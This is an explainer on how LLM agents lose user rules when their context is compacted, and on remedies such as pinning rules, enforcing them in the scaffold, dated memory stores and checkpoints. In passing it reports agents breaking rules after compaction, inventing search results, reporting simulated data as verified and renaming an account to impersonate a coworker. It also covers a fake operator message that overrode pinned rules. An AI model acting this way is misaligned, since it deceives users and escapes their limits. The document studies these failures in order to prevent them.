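Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the organization-specific rules but by only 6 for the general norms. A model will protect a social security number without a reminder, but it can't infer a company's $100 limit. A safety test that covers only general norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

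The tight word limit on Chen's summaries made violations more common. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 to 300 words increased the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23 to 88 percent, and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent. But the problem also appeared with LangMem, a summarizing component that developers can install. With it, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95 percent of 20 runs and GLM in 70 percent, although GLM had never broken them after compaction in the main test. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 percent after four compactions in another of Chen's tests.

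### A missing rule or a long prompt

Agents can drift from their instructions even without compaction, so Chen tested whether context length caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when the full 5,900-token history included it. Given a summary without the rule, the model broke it 60 percent of the time. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, violations returned to zero, so the rule's absence must have caused them.

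But 5,900 tokens is short for an agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues placed a rule at the start of agent transcripts of about 100,000 tokens and asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. It chose correctly 46 percent of the time with no rule, 65 percent with the rule at the start of the full transcript, and 98 percent with the rule directly after a summary. The distant rule had about a third of the effect of the recent one, and almost no effect on two smaller models. Repeating important rules near the end of a long prompt can therefore be worthwhile even if the scaffold never compacts the transcript.

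Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using only the five organization-specific tasks. Each figure is the violation rate over 15 episodes:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The choice of summarizer affected the violation rate about twice as much as the choice of agent. The average rate ranged from 9 to 60 percent across summarizers and from 29 to 55 percent across agents. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent is therefore stronger than the table supports. GLM's good record in the main test came largely from its summaries, since it often broke the rules when it worked from another model's. A developer who switches to a cheaper summarizer, even if the agent hasn't changed, should test again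 whether it follows the rules.

### How often summaries keep a rule

*Lost in Compaction* also introduces a benchmark for this question, called COMPINT in an earlier version of the paper and CONPACT in the current one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted one of 15 user instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", into three kinds of long transcripts. They then checked whether the instruction appeared in the compacted text.

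On average, only 17 percent of the instructions survived, with a range from 0 to 98 percent. The lowest scores came from simple methods, such as keeping only the last five turns. Among the summarizing models, how many survived depended heavily on the prompt. Anthropic's general prompt calls for anything that would help continue the task. The prompt from Pi, which OpenClaw also uses, has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

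| Summarizer and prompt | Agent runs | Web research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

The GPT-5.4-mini transcripts were about twice as long, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. With both models, the heading helped in agent runs and research but not in chats. The chats had hundreds of turns and moved between topics, which may have made an early instruction look obsolete.

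Users can make a rule more likely to survive a summary by stating it late in the conversation, marking it as important or repeating it, although more than about ten repetitions added little. The researchers also added to Anthropic's prompt an explicit instruction to preserve every lasting constraint. On the chats, this raised retention from 1 to 25 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen3-30B. Stronger models may lose fewer rules, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Salle and colleagues' count, but even that model lost some.

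Losing a rule in a summary does not always change what the agent does. In 126 coding runs with constraints from real GitHub issues, no summarizer kept more than 29 percent of the constraints, yet the model still chose the answer that followed them at least 80 percent of the time. The agent had done its earlier work while it could see the constraint, so the summary may have contained other hints of it.

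### Storing rules outside the summary

The simplest way to preserve rules without relying on the summary is to put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that many scaffolds send unchanged with every request. When Chen put the rule there, compaction caused no extra violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

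The system prompt suits rules that the developer knows in advance, but Yue's instruction arrived during the conversation. For such rules, the scaffold can keep a separate list and insert it word for word after every summary. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It added about 47 tokens per compaction and brought violations to zero in all seven models. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99 percent of permitted actions, such as a purchase under the limit, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the full history.

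To build the list of rules, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy out any instruction meant to last. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the inserted rules, depending on the kind of transcript. With the list placed after the summary, the acting model chose the answer that followed the rules 93 to 96 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token transcript took at most 13 seconds. Qwen3.5-9B did worst on rules about actions, such as asking before sending a message, and missed 12 percent of them. Breaking these rules often does the most harm, so users should be able to see the list and add to it.

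*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends checking the summary after each compaction. The scaffold extracts a list of rules from trusted user messages before any outside text enters the context. After compaction, a model compares the summary with the list. If a rule is missing, ordinary code then either blocks the summary or repairs it. Nobody has yet measured how much overhead this adds or how well it works on real failures.

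### Where re-inserting a rule fails

Chen's zero percent and the 13 deletions in the inbox test came from different conditions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Chen's agents each received one request and gave one command. The inbox agents worked for many steps with the reminder only at the start, while a user kept urging them to continue. A rule in the prompt makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

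Rules also change, but the extractor in *Lost in Compaction* only adds to its list. Suppose a user says "Don't send emails for me" and an hour later says "You can send them now". The list will contain either two contradictory instructions or only the obsolete one, and the scaffold will insert the list again after every summary.

A false update can also override a genuine rule. In one of Chen's tests, a recent fake operator message that purported to replace the pinned rules raised violations from 0 to 17 percent. When the rules were labelled as ones that no message could override, the rate was still 10 percent. A model can't reliably tell from the text alone who wrote it, so Chen argues that real changes need a separate channel, such as a settings page that only the operator can open.

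Finally, pinning only works when there is an explicit rule for the scaffold to copy. If a user rejects several drafts for being too informal, the preference is clear from the history, but no single sentence states it.

### A permission granted and then revoked

Suppose the warehouse agent's standing instructions require it to ask the manager before it ships any order worth more than $500. At step 20, the manager writes, "I'm away today, so ship those without asking me." At step 60, the manager writes, "I'm back. Ask me again from now on." If a customer orders item_12, which costs $700, at step 120, the agent should ask the manager before shipping it.

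Suppose the scaffold in a history-only design compacts the history at steps 40 and 90. The first summary is likely to include the permission, because the agent is using it. If the second summary keeps the permission but omits the message from step 60, the agent ships the item. Losing both messages would be safer, because the agent would still have standing instructions to ask.

A state-only agent has one entry for the permission, which changes to "true" at step 20 and to "false" at step 60. If both updates are right, nothing in the prompt contradicts the entry. But if the model misses the second update, the manager's message disappears from the next prompt and the agent can't notice the mistake.

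With the combined design, the agent could still find the message from step 60 in its history until the second compaction. After that, the summary and the record may disagree. The instructions should make the record decisive for permissions, and the scaffold should leave it out of the compaction. A useful entry at step 120 would be:

```
"large_orders_without_asking": {
  "allowed": false,
  "granted": "manager, step 20",
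  "revoked": "manager, step 60"
}
```

Marking a permission as revoked is better than deleting its entry. If a summary still mentions the permission, the dates in the entry show that it no longer applies.

In all three designs, the scaffold itself can keep this entry, update it only when the manager changes the setting, and check it before running a Ship command for a large order. Then, if a bad summary leads the agent to attempt an unauthorized shipment, the scaffold will block the command.

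### Enforcing rules in the scaffold

Claude Code works this way for some rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program, rather than the model, enforces permission rules. The program first checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require it to ask the user, then rules that allow the action. A similar rule for the delete command could have stopped Yue's agent regardless of what its summary contained.

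Instructions in the conversation get weaker protection. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews many of the agent's actions and blocks those that conflict with an instruction such as "don't push". Anthropic warns that this reviewer rereads such instructions from the transcript each time, so it too can lose them when the transcript is compacted. The company advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule. The reviewer does guard against one failure from the inbox test, because a restriction stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent judges that a condition has been met.

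Many rules are too vague for such controls. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold developers' standing instructions for Claude Code. Yan searched them for words such as "must" and "never", used a model to classify the results, and found 870 security rules. Only about 4 to 16 percent matched a built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A deny rule can block the command "npm publish", but no built-in control can check whether a log entry contains a customer's secret. Yan didn't count controls that need extra code, so developers could enforce some of the remaining rules by writing their own checks.

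Enforcement also has to handle changes that affect only part of a task. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores permissions outside the prompt, along with the facts each one depends on. In the paper's example, an agent books flights for passengers A and B, and the user changes B's travel date. The system cancels the approval for B's old flight but keeps everything the user approved for A. If B's new flight costs more than the user allowed, the system asks for a higher limit for B alone.

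For a payment with a price limit, their rule amounts to this, where each term is 1 if true and 0 if false:

payment authorized = payment based on current facts × price within limit × limit still authorized

With a limit of $100, a current quote of $80 gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the quote rises to $120, the system first recalculates the payment. This makes the facts current again, but the payment now exceeds the limit, so the result is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. If the user withdraws the limit, the last term becomes 0 whatever the quote. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that the method improved both safety and task success for three models on simulated airline and retail tasks. Developers have to write out the conditions for each action in advance, which is practical for refunds and bookings but harder for open-ended work.

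An approval can also take effect more than once. If the manager approves one $700 shipment and the command times out, the agent may send it again, and both may go through. Shah and Kathrotia point out that this can happen when agents retry, replan, delegate work or restart after a crash, even if each attempt uses a fresh single-use token. They recommend storing a count outside the prompt of how many times the agent has used each approval. The scaffold can then refuse the second shipment even if the summary includes the approval but omits the first attempt.

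## Adding memory that the agent can search

A memory store keeps information outside the context window, where the agent can search for it or load it later. This suits most of what an agent learns, because the agent rarely needs any given item and nobody knows in advance which items it will need or when. Rules must apply at every step, so they belong in the prompt or in the scaffold's own checks.

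An agent can keep a memory store of information that may matter later, in addition to its state record of what is true now. In the earlier example, the agent shipped item_12 because its state record didn't show that the item had come on truck 9, whose cooling had failed. If the delivery message had been in a memory store, the agent could have searched for "truck 9" and found the item.

When item_12 moves, the state record has to change, but a store can keep both locations because someone may ask where the item used to be. *MoM* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding the relevant record, which better retrieval can do, from deciding which value is current. An agent that looks up current locations in a store has to make that decision again at every search.

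### What to save

The simplest policy is to save everything. Text takes up little disk space, and the agent doesn't have to guess what it will need. The drawback is that a later search can return a hundred mentions of item_12.

A selective store needs a rule about what to keep. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, instructs the assistant to save lasting facts and preferences about the user, procedures it can reuse, and the results of tasks it did for the user. It should leave out general knowledge, passing discussion and details about other people, even when the user shares them. If a stretch of conversation contains nothing lasting, the assistant only files the raw text under its date.

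Keeping the raw text is a sensible precaution, because a detail mistakenly left out of memory is then harder to find but not lost.

### Four forms of store

Many current designs go back to MemGPT, a 2023 system that borrowed the idea of paging from operating systems. With paging, a computer that runs short of fast memory moves some data to disk and brings it back when a program needs it. According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information between sessions, MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and keeps long-term information in external storage.

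Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, built a version of it to compare with their own system. The agent has a notepad of up to 4,000 characters that stays in the prompt, and an unlimited archive where it can store passages. As the context fills, the scaffold warns the agent to save anything it will need. The scaffold then removes the oldest messages until about half the window is free and replaces them with a summary. The agent can still search the removed messages.

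A searchable raw log is simpler because the agent doesn't have to organize what it stores. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026), GPT-4o-mini searched unaltered chat logs by keyword, with no limit on the number of searches. It averaged 58.2 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 53.2 percent for the best system that first reorganized the chats into a structured memory. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the gap may differ for current ones.

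Some memory systems, such as Mem0, store short extracted facts instead of the original text. A fact like "item_12 is fragile" is quicker to read than the ten messages it came from, but the extraction may leave out the reason or the exceptions.

Linked records combine short notes with the original text. Hsu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Organize then Retrieve*, describe a system in which one model files the raw text of every step in dated folders and writes notes that refer back to it. A smaller model then browses the folders and picks out what the main agent needs. Its training reward compares the text it chose, C, with the evidence the answer required, E:

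reward = |C ∩ E| ÷ |C ∪ E|

Suppose the answer requires five passages and the model picks four, three of them correct. The two sets share three of their six distinct passages, so the reward is 0.5. Missing a needed passage and adding an unneeded one both lower the reward.

### GrepMem: the whole history as plain text

Yang and colleagues named their system GrepMem after grep, a standard command for finding lines of text that match a pattern. The scaffold appends every message, tool output and summary to a text file. Compaction works as usual, but after the first compaction the agent also gets a tool that searches the file.

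A search for "truck 9|cooling" would return every line that contains either phrase, oldest first, with a line of surrounding text and the step it came from. By default the tool shows ten matches at a time, but it can also return only the number of matches. It needs no index or second model.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B separately with GrepMem and four other ways of managing context, using the same 4,000 tasks each time. Of these, 70 percent were single research questions, 15 percent were sets of three questions, and 15 percent were artificial streams of records. The reward depended only on the answers, so the model had to learn on its own when to search and what to write in a summary. Every agent had a context window of about 32,000 tokens.

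They then used ContextBench, which feeds the agent up to 968,000 tokens of records and only afterwards asks 24 questions about them. Some streams require exact values, while others require the agent to find or count entries in a service log. A separate test, BCP-Multi, gives the agent three research questions at the start and asks for all the answers at the end. Each cell shows accuracy before and after training:

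| Method | Exact values | Log entries | Three research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 10.9% → 13.9% | 6.6% → 6.6% | 45.2% → 38.1% |
| Masking old tool outputs | 13.3% → 20.7% | 5.5% → 6.6% | 18.6% → 34.8% |
| MemGPT-style | 95.8% → 99.9% | 48.9% → 50.0% | 34.4% → 39.9% |
| GrepMem | 93.9% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 95.3% | 40.9% → 46.9% |

GrepMem scored 95 to 97 percent on ContextBench, while the two methods that discard text scored at most 21 percent. The MemGPT-style agent also kept all the text and was slightly better than GrepMem at finding exact values. It did much worse on the log questions, perhaps because its search returns five whole messages at a time, while GrepMem can find and count single lines.

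On the research questions, GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over summaries is less convincing. The summary agent got worse during training, and its score before training was only 1.7 points below GrepMem's final score. Scores also moved by several points between checkpoints. The summary agent scored 42.9 percent at the evaluation just before the reported one.

The increase in token use was small where search was useful. GrepMem processed 2.51 million tokens per ContextBench stream, 19 percent more than the summary agent, while the MemGPT-style agent processed 8.60 million. But on questions about recordings of other agents' work, GrepMem searched about 19 times per recording and used 2.3 times as many tokens as the summary agent, for a gain of 0.9 points. Many of those questions were about causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

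The method depends on the agent knowing which words to look for. If the delivery message called the truck "vehicle 9", a search for "truck 9" would miss it. Yang and colleagues also tested the method on only one small model.

### Why a saved history didn't help coding agents

Salle and colleagues also saved the full history to a file, but their coding agents scored no higher with it. The number of compactions doesn't explain the difference, because GrepMem agents compacted 25 to 27 times on each set of research questions, about as often as GPT-5.3-Codex did at the lowest threshold.

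Training explains some of it. GrepMem found exact values almost as well before training as after, but on the research questions the untrained agent did worse with the search tool than with summaries alone, while the trained agent did better. The coding agents were not specially trained to use the saved file.

Whether the agent can still find the information elsewhere probably matters more. In one test by Yang and colleagues, every agent could search the original material directly. GrepMem scored 46.3 percent and summaries scored 45.5 percent, so letting the agent search its own history as well barely helped. A coding agent can usually search the original material too, because its work is on disk.

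In *CliffCompaction* (2026), coding agents running Kimi K2.7 took more steps per bug with the context limited to 16,000 tokens than with the full context, and almost all the extra steps were spent rereading files. The agents reread less after a summary than after methods that left a visible gap, possibly because the summary looked complete enough.

The type of task also affects how much information exists only in the context, because a search agent accumulates its findings there while a coding agent saves its progress in files. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacted runs after 25, 50 or 75 percent of the work. As compaction came later, the average score fell from 52.9 to 34.6 percent on search tasks but rose from 64.0 to 86.1 percent on coding tasks.

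Before adding a searchable history, a developer can check where else the agent could find details that the summary leaves out. A coding agent can usually reread source code in the file itself, but a user's instructions may exist only in the history, so saving it could still help.

### FlowState: state entries linked to their evidence

FlowState, the system by Li and colleagues that links state entries to tool outputs, uses one set of entries as both its state record and its memory store. Each entry is one of five types: user preferences, raw observations from tools, facts taken from those observations, the agent's judgements, and finished work.

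Suppose a user books hotel A for $200 and wants to switch if hotel B becomes cheaper. Several requests later, B drops to $160. The agent's entry for the booking links to A's cancellation terms, and those link to the text of the hotel's policy. The agent follows the links and finds that cancelling costs $80. Switching would cost $160 + $80 = $240, so it keeps hotel A.

The prompt contains an index of earlier entries with a short summary of each, while the full entries stay outside it. At every step the model can change the current state, open old entries, and take an action. An opened entry appears in the next prompt along with the names of entries linked to it. The model can revise entries from the current request but can't alter or delete older ones.

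Li and colleagues compared FlowState with the full history, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both. MemoryArena tests agents on groups of tasks in which later tasks depend on earlier ones, and τ³-Bench tests them on customer service.

| Task | Success with full history | Success with FlowState | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryArena, shopping | 0% | 5.3% | −15% |
| MemoryArena, group travel | 0.4% | 0.7% | −44% |
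| MemoryArena, mathematics | 30.0% | 37.5% | −73% |
| MemoryArena, physics | 55.0% | 60.0% | −52% |
| τ³-Bench, airline | 58.0% | 78.0% | −61% |
| τ³-Bench, retail | 73.7% | 81.6% | −22% |

The average gains are 4.55 points on MemoryArena and 13.95 on τ³-Bench, with about 40 percent fewer tokens on each. But both agents nearly always failed the shopping and travel tasks, which count as successes only if every part is right. FlowState still completed more of the parts than the other agent (43 percent versus 21 percent in shopping). The physics scores are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests there were about 20 problems, so the gain there may come from a single problem.

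In a further test that kept all old entries in the prompt, the agent used 2.6 times as many tokens on shopping and succeeded slightly less often. In another, fixed rules wrote the entries after each request, instead of the model writing them during the work, and success fell to zero on both shopping and travel.

Adding a memory store doesn't always improve results. On the physics problems, the agent succeeded 35 percent of the time with Mem0, compared with 55 percent with the full history. A system that combined a compact state with keyword search over past records scored 40 percent.

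### When an old memory is worse than none

A store that only grows will eventually contain facts that are no longer true. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens then. Their simulated agent had to choose the right tool for each task and could remember which tool had worked before. In one phase of the test, the tools that had worked stopped working and others took their place. These are the success rates in that phase:

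| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Keeps everything (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Replaces a memory after a new success | 0.210 |
| Retires a memory after repeated failures | 0.950 |

The agent did worse with append-only memory than with no memory, because it kept returning to a tool that no longer worked. Replacing old memories with new ones didn't help, because this version stored only successes, and the agent had none to store as long as it used the old tool. A memory system therefore has to count failures as evidence too.

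A simple program, not a language model, chose the tools in this test. The result shows that old memories can trap an agent that relies on them, but not how often this would happen with a language model.

Zhou and colleagues retire a memory by a rule based on its record. After s successes and f failures, its estimated reliability is

q = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

The system retires the memory if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule alone would be slow, because a memory with ten successes would need 25 failures to bring q down to 11 ÷ 37, or 0.297. So once there are at least three recent results, the system also retires the memory if fewer than 34 percent of them were successes. If "recent" means the last three, two failures are enough to retire it.

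They also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let x be the probability that a search returns an outdated memory, y the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the gain in success from memories that are still right. The agent would do better without memory if

x × y > b

If outdated memories appear in 60 percent of searches and the agent follows half of them, they lower performance by 30 percentage points. Searchable memory helps overall only if the correct memories raise performance by more than that.

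Another test did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that later statements had replaced. The model scored 0.583 when memory kept every version of a fact and 0.890 when the system retired the old versions. Overwriting the old values worked just as well in this test, also giving 0.890, because the new facts were stated directly and did not have to be inferred from failures.

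Retiring old facts did not solve every problem. On a version with a far longer input, the system scored zero, while append-only memory scored 0.350. The system also has to recognize when two memories are about the same thing. When the researchers mislabelled a fifth of the memories in the tool test, success fell from 0.950 to 0.777.

### Two memories of one item

Suppose the warehouse agent has no state record and looks up locations in its memory store. When a customer orders item_12 at step 200, the search returns two memories:

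```
item_12 is on shelf_42
item_12 is on shelf_7
```

Both match the search equally well, and nothing in the text shows which is current. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this situation with real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Two models answered 468 questions from the top five search results. The first result was the same in both conditions, but in one the older versions came after it:

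| Model | Old versions included, no dates | Old versions included, with dates | Old versions removed, no dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33% | 98% | 98% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68% | 96% | 98% |

Adding dates to the memories almost removed the problem. If the two memories read "confirmed at step 2" and "confirmed at step 3", the agent can see that shelf 7 is the later location. A developer who keeps old versions should show a date with every memory, which takes only a few tokens.

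The date has to be the time when the fact was true, though, which can differ from when the agent learned it. Suppose a worker hands in an inspection report at step 190 that lists item_12 on shelf 42 as of step 2. The report is now the newest message in the store, but it describes the oldest situation. The scaffold should record both times and compare facts by when they were true.

The later fact doesn't always replace the earlier one. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against a single rule that the newest memory wins, because a conflict can have different causes. For the two shelves, they would be:

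| What happened | What to do with "item_12 is on shelf_42" |
|---|---|
| The item moved to shelf 7 | Retire it, and keep it as a record of where the item was |
| The first report was wrong | Mark it as an error, so that nobody uses it as history either |
| There are two units of the same product | Keep both memories active, and give each unit its own number |

In this case the item moved, so the retired memory might look like this:

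```
{
  "about": "location of item_12",
  "value": "shelf_42",
  "true_from": "step 2",
  "true_until": "step 3",
  "status": "retired",
  "source": "log, step 2"
}
```

An ordinary search should now return only shelf 7. If the owner asks how often the item has moved, the agent can also search the retired memories. For the shipment itself, the agent would do better with a state record with one entry for the item, or a fresh query of the stock database.

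### Retiring a memory

Some systems gradually forget memories that the agent doesn't use. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, calls this passive forgetting. It helps when the store needs to stay small, but a memory's age and how often it's used are poor guides to whether it's true. The system might drop the note about truck 9 because the agent hasn't needed it for months, yet keep an outdated location because the agent keeps looking it up.

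The alternative is to retire a memory when something contradicts it, which requires detecting that the two are related. Many systems do this by comparing the wording, which fails easily. In one of Murshed's tests, a system that replaced similarly worded memories put the current fact first for 86 percent of questions when every statement used a person's full name, but only 51 percent when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". In a warehouse, item numbers make related memories easier to match, provided that every message uses them.

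Before retiring a memory, *MEMOIR* (2026) looks for pairs of memories with very similar meanings and signs of a contradiction. A model then judges each pair from three angles, including whether both memories could be true at once. If the newer memory passes, the system marks the older one as retired but doesn't delete it. So far this step has passed only small technical tests.

Marking a memory as outdated helps only if the search uses the mark. Murshed found that Graphiti, a store that links facts and records when each was valid, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search ignored the marks. The top result was current for only 35 percent of questions, which rose to 83 percent when the search put valid facts first. A recent version of Mem0 no longer had the step that decides whether a new memory should update an old one. Developers should test their store by changing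 a fact and asking for it again, and repeat the test after each upgrade.

New information can make a memory outdated without directly contradicting it. Suppose the warehouse announces that it has closed the aisle containing shelf 42. The memory "shelf 42 is the best place for heavy items" is now useless, even though the announcement mentions neither the shelf nor heavy items. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for such cases, and Ding and colleagues report that agents tested on it often acted on outdated memories. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that when one becomes outdated, the system can check those that depend on it.

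If a customer asks the company to erase an address, retiring it by marking it as old isn't enough. Ding and colleagues point out that deleting a memory often leaves copies in summaries and other derived records. A complete text log makes deletion harder, because its usefulness depends on keeping everything. The scaffold needs a way to find and remove specific text from the log, along with anything the agent wrote based on that text.

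Research has concentrated on the earlier stages of memory. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they deal with, and one work could count under several:

| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 |
| Writing | 200 |
| Updating | 127 |
| Auditing | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Undoing the effects of a bad memory | 27 |

These estimates come from a selected set of papers, not the whole field. But most of the search rounds targeted work on correction, deletion and recovery, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from neglecting those topics. None of the 435 works reported how often an agent recovered from corrupted memory, or what resources the recovery took.

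## Finding the first error in a failed run and recovering

Suppose a customer writes at step 30 to cancel order 81, and the warehouse agent cancels order 18 instead. It marks order 18 as cancelled in its state record, puts item_12 back on the shelf, refunds $40 and emails the customer who placed order 18. Nobody notices until step 60, when that customer asks where the item is.

Correcting the state record alone would leave the refund and the email as they are. Taking back the refund alone would leave an agent that still treats the order as cancelled. A full repair starts by stopping the agent and then takes four steps:

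1. Find the first wrong commitment, the earliest step at which the agent adopted a false fact or bad decision that led to the failure. Here it is step 30, although the complaint came at step 60.
2. Find what it changed. Search the log from step 30 onwards for every record entry, summary, memory, message and command that depended on the error.
3. Restore the agent's record to a copy from just before step 30. Then reapply later updates that had nothing to do with the error, such as the arrival of another item at step 45.
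4. Repair the effects in the world, and enter both the effects and the repairs in the restored record, because the old copy contains neither.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, sort the effects of an agent's actions into three types, which call for different repairs:

| Effect | Type | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| item_12 went back on the shelf | Reversible | Pack it again |
| The customer received $40 | Compensatable | Ask the customer to pay again |
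| The customer received a cancellation email | Irreversible | Send a correction |

The search should also cover what the agent failed to do. Order 81 is still open, and it may ship.

### Where errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began, what evidence contradicted it and which safeguards could have caught it.

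The typical error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was about two-thirds of the run's length. In 42 percent of runs, the error was a bad decision despite adequate information. In 26 percent, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran, and in 11 percent, it misread or dropped an observation.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents tried to correct course in 34 runs but never fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief. The sample exaggerates this problem because it excludes runs that recovered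 and succeeded.

This table shows how many of the failures each safeguard could have reached:

| Safeguard | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| A source attached to every stored fact | 38% |

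Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had spread to state shared with other agents.

These are Claude's untested judgements about what would have helped. No person annotated the same runs for comparison, although the starting point Claude chose was within one step of an existing human label in 59 percent of the cases that had one. In 92 runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system. Restoring an agent's own state would probably suffice less often for agents that send emails and payments.

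Wang and colleagues also found failures that no agent had caused. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter crashed the run, and in 25 of these the scaffold then produced a final answer by itself. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of the 25. It helps to check the log for a crash before looking for a mistake by the model.

### Tracing an error to its consequence

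The first mistake in a failed run's log may be harmless, because a failed run usually contains many errors that did not cause the failure. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people mark every error in 50 failed runs and counted 381, or almost eight per run. Of the 331 that were not their run's critical error, the agents later repaired 62 percent, and another 7 percent had no effect.

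TrajDebug is their method for finding the error that matters:

1. A model looks for conflicts at each step. It has to quote both the agent's wrong commitment and the text that contradicts it, such as "cancel order 81" in the customer's message. Without both quotations, the conflict doesn't count.
2. The method groups conflicts over the same fact or instruction into one error, so that an agent that repeats a false belief ten times has made one error.
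3. It follows each error forward to see whether the agent corrected it and whether it left a lasting effect. A lasting effect can be an irreversible change, a violation that persists to the end, or a correction that took up more than half the run.
4. A model chooses the error with a lasting effect that best explains the failure, and reports the step where it began.

Across seven sets of failed runs, TrajDebug using Qwen3-235B identified the exact step containing the error in 34.1 percent of cases on average, compared with 25.7 percent when the same model read the log and answered directly. It was right in 52.8 percent of customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but in only 24.4 percent of coding runs, which averaged 120. A developer can start reading at the step it identifies, then test the answer by correcting that step and rerunning the agent from there.

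TrajDebug's diagnoses may also help an agent on a second attempt. When GLM-5.1 received one before retrying the tasks it had failed, its average success rate rose from 78 to 89 percent. Simply asking the model for a diagnosis raised the rate to 87 percent, and the published rates imply a difference of only four tasks out of 264. The comparison did not include a retry without feedback, so part of both gains may come from having a second attempt.

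The critical errors in Qi and colleagues' own customer-service and coding runs often came in the middle or late, unlike the early ones that Wang and colleagues found. These agents spend their first steps gathering information, so they make their important decisions later. Searching only the first fifth of a log would therefore often miss the critical error.

### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run that the scaffold can return to. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose checkpoints save the model's context and the files in its workspace at the same moment. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note on what went wrong. The scaffold then restores the context and the files and adds the note.

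In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue some image files without changing them. Six of the files were deliberately malformed. The model ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote those six. An agent that continued from there could not recreate them exactly and met 9 of the 10 requirements. An agent that started over each time also lost its finished repairs, and met 8 requirements after 26 restarts. The agent with checkpoints returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and met all 10.

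To find out which parts mattered, Zhuang and colleagues removed them one at a time on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4:

| After a failure, the scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carries on from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restores context and files, and adds a note | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

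Two of the partial versions did worse than continuing the run. If the scaffold restores only the context, the agent resumes with a description of files that have since changed. Without the note, the agent can make the same decision again, which is the problem Wang and colleagues expected in 56 of their runs. In *AgentRewind*, the agent learned the first requirement it had not met from an automatic check, an advantage that many real tasks lack.

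*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that recovery must restore the context the model will see next as well as the stored state. The experiment supports the view that restoring either one alone is not enough.

Restoring a checkpoint can't undo anything outside the workspace. If the agent has already emailed another company, restoring an earlier checkpoint erases its memory of sending the email but doesn't unsend it, so the agent may send it again. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring that agent to an earlier checkpoint would not have changed the account's name back.

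### Leaving the repair to the agent

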